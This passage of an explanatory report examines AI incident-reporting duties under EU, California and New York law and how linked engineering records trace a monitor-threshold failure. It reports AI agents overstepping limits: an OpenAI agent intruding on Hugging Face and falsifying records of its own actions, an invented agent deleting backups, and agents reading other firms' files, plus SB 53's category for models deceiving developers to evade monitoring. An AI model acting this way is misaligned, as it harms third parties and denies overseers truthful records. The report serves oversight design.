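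The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, however, give the two later dates for incident reporting as well. This reading is more convincing, because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk doesn't yet apply. On this reading, no provider has a duty under Article 73 in December 2026.

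Some products may escape the duty for much longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the high-risk rules will cover a listed system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the start date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives a company a reason not to improve an old product. Anyone who proposes a major change to such a product should state in the change request whether the change will bring the system under Article 73.

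The guidance was not final either. The European Commission published a draft in September 2025 and asked for comments by 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Lawyers expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). In August 2026, Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft, so companies should treat its examples as provisional.

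### Why Article 73(6) restricts repairs

Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not investigate in ways that alter evidence of the causes. An engineer who retrains a model to see whether a fault disappears could destroy the only faulty copy, and an authority would then have to rely on the company's account of what was wrong.

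The article restricts investigations, but the Commission's draft extends this to any change that could hinder the authorities' assessment, including changes to settings. On a strict reading, an engineer would have to notify the authorities before rolling back a dangerous threshold, even at night.

For most systems, the engineer can avoid the conflict by stopping the system without altering it and copying its settings, logs and model version. The company can then send a short notice and begin repairs. But stopping a system that people depend on, such as one that helps run a hospital ward, could injure someone. The final guidance should explicitly allow emergency repairs in such cases, provided the company preserves what evidence it can and informs the authority straight afterwards.

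### General-purpose models

Article 55 already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus left the duties for these models on their original timetable.

The Act doesn't convert that phrase into a number of days, but the Code of Practice does. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is one way to show compliance. According to act legal, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of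 resolving it.

The five-day category is especially relevant to the intrusions of 2026, since an agent can break into a company's systems without injuring anyone. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the attack.

### California and New York

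California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

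A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The duty applies to every frontier developer, meaning one that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research website. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. California also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

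The public won't see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It must also publish an anonymised summary every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Anonymity will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. Informed readers may be able to guess the company from a usefully detailed description of an incident, but other developers will learn little if the office removes those details.

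CalMatters reported that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, crediting California's law as its basis, and that a later rewrite would bring the two laws closer together. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). For incident reporting, the main difference is New York's 72-hour limit, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer could delay the deadline by investigating slowly. A company subject to both laws should prepare its first report to meet New York's deadline and send additional findings to California later, since SB 53 allows amended reports.

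### Three invented events

Suppose a hospital's triage program labels a patient as low risk, a doctor sends him home, and he dies of a condition the doctor would otherwise have found. The Commission's draft uses a very similar case to illustrate indirect causation. Once Article 73 applies, the provider of a high-risk triage program will have up to 10 days to report the death.

However, if the program is a medical device, Article 73(10) limits reports under the AI Act to infringements of fundamental rights. The manufacturer reports the death under the EU's medical device rules, which already apply. In California, the case isn't a critical safety incident, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe and a wrong risk score isn't a loss of control of a frontier model.

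In the second event, a frontier developer's agent leaves its assigned task, enters another company's computer system and reads its files. Nobody is injured. Article 73 probably doesn't apply, because the agent is not a high-risk system and the Commission would count only large-scale, significant interference with fundamental rights. Under the Code of Practice, the developer would probably have five days to report the cybersecurity breach if it was serious. SB 53 requires a report only if the agent deceived its developer in the way the law describes, and an agent that uses an open connection hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. If the files contain personal data, data protection law may require a separate report.

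In IR-009, the invented coding agent deleted a customer's backups and staff restored them. Writing software is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, and the customer lost no data, so neither the EU nor California would require a report.

| Invented event | Article 73, once it applies | Article 55 and the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after a faulty triage result | Yes, within 10 days, unless the program is a medical device | Possibly, within 10 days, if a systemic-risk model contributed | No |
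| Agent reads another company's files | Probably not | Probably, within 5 days, if the breach is serious | No, unless the agent deceived its developer as the law describes |
| IR-009 | No | No | No |

### Where near misses fall outside the law

IR-009 would have been far worse if the customer had not kept a second copy, but Article 73 does not cover harm that was avoided. If a patient has died and an AI program probably contributed, the provider must report it, even without being certain of the cause. If a nurse corrects the same mistake in time, there is no serious incident, even though the fault could kill the next patient.

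EU lawmakers drew the line differently in the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, under which an incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption to a service. The organisation must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. SB 53's category for deceptive models also allows for a report before anyone is hurt, but only if the deception reveals a greater risk of catastrophe.

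The legal definitions may also miss harm that builds up across several systems. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one event. They cite pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit agreement. Each provider could then honestly report that its own program had worked as intended. The paper calls for the guidance to state that interactions between systems can produce unexpected behaviour. This would help, but someone would also need to combine information from several companies, because no single company could see the whole pattern.

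### The case for compulsion

Companies that disclose an incident can lose customers, attract lawsuits and embarrass themselves, while much of the benefit goes to competitors who learn from the mistake. Few companies disclose incidents voluntarily. Rishi Bommasani, who works with a Stanford University group that tracks AI transparency, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies in a recent study regularly produced incident reports.

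Suppose a company has a legal duty to report an incident, and disclosure would cost it $5 million in lost business. If the company stays silent, the incident may still become public, with probability p, and the company would then lose the same $5 million and pay a fine of F million dollars. Silence therefore costs an average of p × (5 + F) million dollars, which is cheaper than disclosure whenever p is below 5/(5 + F).

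Without a fine, hiding an incident is cheaper than reporting it unless exposure is certain. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum for each violation of SB 53, hiding it is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below 83%. With a fine of $15 million, that threshold drops to 25%. (The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.) The calculation leaves out the reputational damage from being caught hiding an incident, which would make reporting more attractive. It also leaves out conscience, which evidently matters at some companies, since Anthropic told two of its victims about intrusions they hadn't noticed.

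Under the model, California's fine seems too small to persuade a calculating company to report unless exposure is already likely. Inspections and whistleblower protection strengthen a legal duty by raising p. They may matter more than a larger fine, because a company confident it will never be found out can ignore a fine of any size.

Compulsion also helps the people affected. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), Arnold and Llerena argued that the Hugging Face attack showed a need for better information-sharing requirements. The later Medicare case strengthens their argument, because the portal's owner waited at least 29 days to be told after OpenAI had documented the intrusion. But a duty to tell the state doesn't guarantee that the victim finds out. SB 53's reporting section doesn't require developers to tell the victim, so lawmakers should add that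 requirement.

### The case against compulsion

When a report can lead to a fine, lawyers have good reason to remove speculation about causes, admissions of doubt and anything else the law doesn't require. The authority may receive a report on time that wouldn't help another company avoid the same mistake. Investigators can ask for more, but they have to know what to ask about.

A broad duty can also produce more reports than anyone can read. The invented company's agent takes 20 harmful actions a day, so requiring a report for each would generate 7,300 reports a year from a single product. The Commission cites this danger as a reason to interpret infringements of fundamental rights narrowly. California prioritizes reports from developers. Its emergency office must review them, but it "may review" reports from the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*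 describes the portal that both groups can use.

The most serious objection to mandatory reporting is that it may lead people to hide near misses. A company can't easily hide a death, but an engineer who finds an unused password in an agent's notes can delete it. If recording the password would start a legal inquiry, the engineer has a reason to delete it and managers have a reason not to ask. The company would then lose information it needs for its own safety work.

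These objections are strongest against a broad, punitive duty to report. They are much weaker when the duty covers only a short list of severe events, because there are few reports to read and such events are harder to conceal. Experience in aviation and medicine helps show what each kind of system can achieve.

### What aviation's confidential reports can and can't do

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

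In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or pilots with a recent violation.

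The system has received more than two million reports. This is strong evidence that people will describe their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and gain something by reporting. The total doesn't prove that the reports made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. NASA also warns against using the number of reports to infer how often a problem occurs, since some people report and others don't.

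Aviation has always made some reporting mandatory. US rules require aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Confidential reporting complements these rules by adding near misses that crash investigators would never see.

Aviation's reporting system is harder to copy in AI for two reasons. Immunity gives pilots a reason to report because they have a personal licence to protect. AI engineers usually have no licence, and are more likely to fear losing their job or breaking a confidentiality agreement, which a regulator can't protect them from as easily. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, whereas a detailed report about a frontier model might identify the company and the small team that wrote the report. A neutral body could reduce this risk by combining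 similar reports from several developers before publishing them.

### Why hospitals miss most of the harm

Hospitals offer a better test of whether organisations can report what happens inside them. To take part in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, hospitals must track harm to patients and analyse its causes. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had reviewers search the medical records of a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. The reviewers found cases of harm and asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained them.

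The hospitals' systems had captured only about 14% of the cases. In roughly three-fifths of all cases, hospital managers said staff hadn't regarded the event as reportable. In another quarter, they said staff normally reported such events but hadn't done so this time. Fear or laziness may explain some of these omissions, and managers had an interest in choosing an innocent explanation. But the largest group suggests that staff didn't recognise many events as reportable, a problem that punishment won't solve.

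State laws didn't make up for this. In *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2012), the inspector general estimated that 12% of the harmful events met a state's requirements for compulsory reporting, but that hospitals reported only 1%, or about one in 12 of those the law covered. Most of the unreported events had never entered the hospital's own system, so the people responsible for reporting to the state didn't know about them.

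A later study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), looked at patients from October 2018 and found that hospitals still missed about half the harm after years of attention. They captured a much larger share than the earlier 14%, though the two studies may not have counted captured events in exactly the same way. Staff again often failed to see an event as harm or didn't normally record that kind of event.

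AI companies could do better than hospitals because software can record every action an agent takes, but a log is only useful if someone searches it. Anthropic found its intrusions only when it searched old test runs, much as the inspector general's reviewers found harm in old medical records. The reporting duties in California's law and Article 73 don't set a schedule for such searches. A company that never searches may therefore have nothing to report, and can comply with less work than one that searches carefully.

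### Would a combined system work better?

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, CSET, 2024) draws on systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity to propose combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, people and organisations could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report harm they experienced or discovered.

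The evidence supports combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, because each can find events that the others miss. Compulsory reports cover severe events that a company would prefer to hide. Voluntary reports can reveal near misses, as they do in aviation. Members of the public can report problems that the company hasn't noticed. For example, an unsuccessful job applicant might suspect discrimination before the provider of the recruitment program does.

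California already has much of this structure. Developers must report incidents, and the public can report them through a portal. The state mainly lacks a confidential way to report near misses to a body that can't punish anyone. Its emergency office can share reports with other agencies, so engineers have less reason to trust it than pilots have to trust NASA.

CSET's later proposal for compulsory reporting would also cover near misses. That goes too far if it means every near miss, given the invented company's 7,300 harmful actions a year. A better rule would require reports of only a few kinds that reveal a failure of control, whether or not anyone gets hurt. These could include an agent entering an outside organisation's systems, falsifying the records of its own actions or disabling its monitor. Engineers could report other near misses confidentially, and companies could send regulators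 monthly totals.

The proposal would still depend on people recognising incidents, which is where hospitals had the most trouble. Lawmakers could address this by requiring developers to have an independent reviewer search a random sample of their agents' logs and compare the results with their incident reports. If the reviewer found 20 reportable events and the company had recorded only three, the regulator would know that poor detection explained the low number of reports. Rare events would require a large sample. If one run in 20,000 contained an intrusion, a reviewer would need to search about 60,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one, so software would have to do most of the searching. People could then check the flagged runs and a smaller random selection of the rest.

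## How are the records linked so that a change can be traced?

A reviewer who finds a harmful action in an agent's logs still has to find the decisions that allowed it. This means working out which settings were live at the time, who changed them and why, and what the original design assumed. The reviewer can ask the people involved for the first few weeks, but a year later has to rely on the links those people wrote down between the records.

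### How the links work

Four rules create the links:

- Every record gets a permanent identifier, such as ADR-012.
- Every change request cites the decision it relies on.
- Every release lists the change requests it puts into effect.
- Every incident report names the version and settings that were live, and the recent changes.

At the invented company, change request CR-047 cites architecture decision record ADR-012, which set the monitor's threshold. The company raised the threshold on 18 May 2026 in release R-31, whose notes list CR-047. Incident report IR-009 gives the live threshold, 0.80, and cites CR-047.

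Writers only have to cite older records, because readers can follow the links in both directions. The engineers who wrote ADR-012 in March couldn't have known about CR-047, but anyone can now search for "ADR-012" and find every later record that cites it.

### Backward from the incident

The investigators of IR-009 start with the log, which shows that the deletion scored 0.74. The copy of the live settings shows a threshold of 0.80, so the monitor worked as configured. The notes for R-31 show when 0.80 took effect and point to CR-047. CR-047 gives the reason for the change (staff couldn't read all the alerts) and the test results, which include no file deletions. It also cites ADR-012, which lists the untested assumption that one threshold suits reversible and irreversible actions alike.

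How far back the investigators go affects the remedy they choose. If they stopped at the live settings, they might restore 0.70 and bring back the overload of alerts. If they stopped at CR-047, they might add deletions to the tests and look for a better single threshold. They would learn only from ADR-012 that the company had considered separate thresholds and rejected them for lack of data.

Losing any one link would leave a different gap:

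| Missing link | What the investigators could not establish |
|---|---|
| From IR-009 to the live settings | Whether the monitor failed to raise an alert at 0.70 or correctly stayed silent at 0.80 |
| From the live settings to R-31 | When 0.80 took effect, and so which other actions it had hidden |
| From R-31 to CR-047 | Who approved the change, and that it had solved a real problem |
| From CR-047 to its test results | That the tests included no deletions |
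| From CR-047 to ADR-012 | That the single threshold was an untested assumption |

### Forward from a doubtful assumption

Once the investigators doubt the assumption, they need to know what else depends on it. A search for ADR-012 turns up CR-050, a request to try out a second agent, which maintains customers' databases. Its engineers had reused the monitor with the same threshold, and the company had approved their request on 2 June, during the investigation. The database agent had caused no incident, so tracing backward from IR-009 would not have led to it. But it could delete whole tables of data, so the company suspended the trial.

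The search finds only systems whose engineers cited ADR-012. If someone had copied 0.80 from a settings file without giving a source, the records would show no connection. The company should therefore also search its live systems for every copy of the monitor.

An assumption that nobody wrote down is harder still to trace, and AI-written code contains many of them. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a developer who requests a login system without specifying how to store passwords. The model chooses MD5, an obsolete method that passes every functional test. Wu's tool uses a language model to list such choices, then links each one to the lines of code it governs. If a developer rejects MD5, the tool rewrites only those lines, although it works less well when one edit requires others.

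Wu's 180 test tasks averaged 3.8 hidden assumptions each. On a strict test of how well the design decisions identified by the tool matched a reference list, the best open-source setup achieved an F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines the share of reference decisions that the tool found with the share of its findings that were on the reference list, and a perfect score is 1. The tool's output could help a reviewer ask better questions, but it is far from complete.

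### How the invented example ends

By 12 June the company had added 40 harmful deletions to the monitor's test set. Only 21 of them scored 0.80 or above, compared with 150 of the 200 actions in the original set. The monitor had been weakest on the actions that could do permanent damage. On 19 June the head of safety accepted a new decision.

| Part | Text of the invented ADR-019 |
|---|---|
| Title | ADR-019: A lower alert threshold for irreversible actions |
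| Status | Accepted, 19 June 2026. Supersedes ADR-012. |
| Context | IR-009 showed that a harmful deletion can score below 0.80. |
| Decision | We will keep 0.80 for reversible actions. Any irreversible action that scores 0.50 or above will raise an alert. A person will read every alert. |
| Evidence | 37 of 40 harmful deletions scored 0.50 or above. |
| Consequences | About 12 more alerts a day, or 127 in total. Staff can read 150, so the daily random sample of lower-scoring actions falls from 35 to 23. |
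| Assumption | Our list of irreversible commands is complete. |
| Remaining risk | Some harmful deletions will raise no alert. We have not tested other irreversible actions. |
| Reopen if | A harmful irreversible action raises no alert, the agent gains a new command, or alerts exceed 150 on two consecutive days. |

The new decision is better than the old one, but it also has weaknesses. With three misses in 40, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The company also chose 0.50 after seeing the scores, so a fresh set of deletions would probably give a worse result. The list of commands may have gaps too. For example, the engineers may not have thought to include a command that overwrites a file with an empty one, which destroys the data just as a deletion does.

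The team marks ADR-012 as superseded and leaves the rest of its text unchanged. CR-056, which cites ADR-019 and IR-009, puts the new threshold into effect. Without those citations, a later engineer who found two thresholds might merge them to simplify the code. The head of safety closes IR-009 in July, after the first monthly review of the random sample.

### What makes the trail trustworthy

Links are of little use if someone can alter the linked records without being noticed. Four safeguards make this harder, though none can prove that a record is true.

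Version control records each value of a setting with its date and author. But in Git, the most widely used version control system, programmers can enter any author name unless the company requires digital signatures, and an administrator can rewrite the history. Version control also can't show whether the live system loaded the stored file.

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. One way to enforce this is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint:

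fingerprint *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any letter of the input changes. Editing entry 5 therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. An outsider with a copy of the latest fingerprint can tell that someone has altered the log, but can't tell from the log whether an event went unrecorded or an entry was false from the start. Agents can also falsify records of their own actions, as OpenAI's did, so software outside the agent's control should write the log.

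Separating permissions means that the people who change a system can't edit the records about it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies this principle to audits of AI developers. It proposes keeping the auditors' notes, reports and meeting transcripts in a tamper-proof system, so that a review board can check them if someone appeals. Separate permissions don't prevent collusion, and they don't help when everyone makes the same honest mistake.

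Finally, software can regularly compare the live system with its approved baseline to catch edits that bypassed the change process. The comparison won't detect a problem if a supplier changes a model without renaming it, and it can't show that the approved settings are safe. At the invented company, a comparison on the morning of the incident would have found no difference, because the value was 0.80 in both the live system and the baseline.

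### When AI writes the changes

These safeguards assume that a person looked at each change before approving it, which is becoming less common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

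AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by the end. The total number had risen 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled the gap with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
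| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects and incidents. The company is also unusual in having no limit on its spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound. AI accounted for only part of the 2.09-fold rise. Their main estimate of the gain within individual developers is 1.46-fold.

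Open-source projects show a similar trend. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers in prominent AI repositories were writing fewer comments per thousand lines by June 2026 than in early 2024. Compared with the early-2024 rate for all changes, the rate was 36% for AI-assisted changes and 46% for changes with no detected AI use. Some of the fall may reflect longer changes rather than less careful reading. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help closed without explicit review. Among these, contributors with little stake in the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

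The invented company already sorts its changes by risk. But if 50 arrive on the same day as CR-047, the head of safety needs software to pick out the one that affects the monitor, so she can give it her full attention.

Bodkin and colleagues propose using comprehension audits to check whether that attention is real. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and has the people responsible explain it without AI help. The auditor also reads the decision records and commit messages from the time, because people can study the code after learning of the audit. If they can't explain the work, nobody may release anything that depends on it until they can. If a quarter of all work were poorly understood, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case, while 90 would be needed for the same chance if the share were 5%. No AI developer has tried the method, but the invented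 company could start by having whoever requests a safety-relevant change explain it aloud to the approver.

### When AI writes or checks the records

AI can also write the decision records. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* describes a July 2026 focus group with 22 software practitioners and academics. Participants considered drafting ADRs one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. They broadly agreed that people should still make the architectural decisions, answer for the results and write the rules that AI agents must follow. One participant's team had a rules document that "only humans can touch". The group came from a single conference, and most of those who gave their occupation were academics, so its views may not be typical.

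Participants also use ADRs to give AI agents a memory of a project's earlier decisions, which the agents would otherwise lose between sessions. An error in an ADR can therefore affect every later change an agent makes. If a company's agents read its ADRs, the company should control edits to the ADRs as strictly as edits to a system prompt.

AI can write useful drafts of ADRs. In *GADR*, Da Silva and Gama (2026) had a system write ADRs from transcripts of five real project meetings. The drafts covered about 18 of the 23 decisions that experienced architects had identified, and in 51 of 55 ratings, students who had attended the meetings judged the drafts clear and complete. But the system sometimes recorded a tentative idea as an accepted decision. One draft also included a requirement to support "5000+ Daily Active Users", which nobody had mentioned. The system had taken the figure from another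 project's ADR, which it had retrieved as background.

Automatic scores are a poor way to catch such errors. Dhar and colleagues tested several models on 870 ADRs and measured how closely the drafts resembled the human originals. The models had F1 scores of about 0.80 to 0.85 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. A draft with one invented number could still score well, because nearly all its other words would match. When people judged the drafts, they did not consistently prefer any one method.

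Language models can also check whether code follows an ADR. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 980 ADRs from 109 projects. On 305 decisions that the researchers checked by hand, the models' accuracy ranged from 83% to 91%. The most accurate model found 88% of the violations, and 93% of the violations it reported were real. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers could see the models' answers when they checked the decisions.

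The averages understate how much the errors matter for safety. Of the 92 decisions that models misjudged, 42% concerned infrastructure and deployment, a category that often includes settings such as alert thresholds. The models also tended to give a verdict when the question couldn't be decided from the code alone. They saw only the five most relevant pieces of code for each decision. That might be enough to confirm that a monitor exists, but not that every action passes through it, since a route around it could be elsewhere in the code. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

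### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

Suppose the invented company had never recorded why it raised the threshold, and in August an engineer asks a language model to supply the reason. The model has evidence that the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80 and that alerts fell. It might write, "We raised the threshold to reduce interruptions for customers." That explanation is plausible and fits the evidence, but the real reason was that staff could read only 150 alerts a day.

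The mistake would matter once the company hired more staff, because with enough readers the old threshold would catch more harmful actions than the new one. An engineer who believed the invented reason would leave the threshold at 0.80, unaware that the real reason no longer applied.

Good writing used to be weak evidence that someone had considered the matter, but now it is hardly evidence at all, because a model can explain any change in seconds.

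The best protection is to write the reason for a decision before approval and link it to existing evidence, such as the alert counts from early May. An AI draft made from a recording of the meeting is much better than one made from the finished code, provided the decision-makers correct it. If a team has to reconstruct a reason later, it should label the record as a reconstruction, date it and list the sources.

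### Measuring whether the system works

The most direct measure is the share of live safety-relevant settings that can be traced to an approved change request or decision. If the invented company has 240 such settings and can find approval for 228, its score is 95%. The other 12 still need investigation, because one of them might switch off the monitor.

Any such measure becomes less reliable once managers turn it into a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The company could raise its score to 100% in an afternoon by approving all 12 unexplained settings in a single request. Other measures have similar loopholes:

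| Measure | How a team could game it | A harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Live settings with approval | Approve everything at once, or stop calling awkward settings safety-relevant | Count only approvals that came before the change, and have an outsider draw up the list of settings |
| Change requests that cite a decision | Cite the same old ADR every time | Read a random sample to see whether the ADR supports the change |
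| Incidents traced to a cause | Blame the latest change and stop | Require evidence of what would have happened without it |
| Safety-relevant changes with a human comment | Write "looks fine" | Ask the approver to name a harm that the tests would miss |
| Time needed to trace a setting to its reason | Practise on the settings that auditors usually choose | Pick a setting at random and give no notice |

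A target can also mislead when nobody games it. He and colleagues checked whether developers had met their target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The extra output seems to have been real, but managers couldn't see the decline in human review from the number they were watching.

CR-047 would have scored well on the first two measures in the table, because the head of safety approved it before release and it cited the right decision. So the company also needs a measure that doesn't depend on its paperwork, such as the number of harmful actions that staff find in the daily random sample. It can also test the comparison software by having someone outside the monitoring team change a harmless setting without approval and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.
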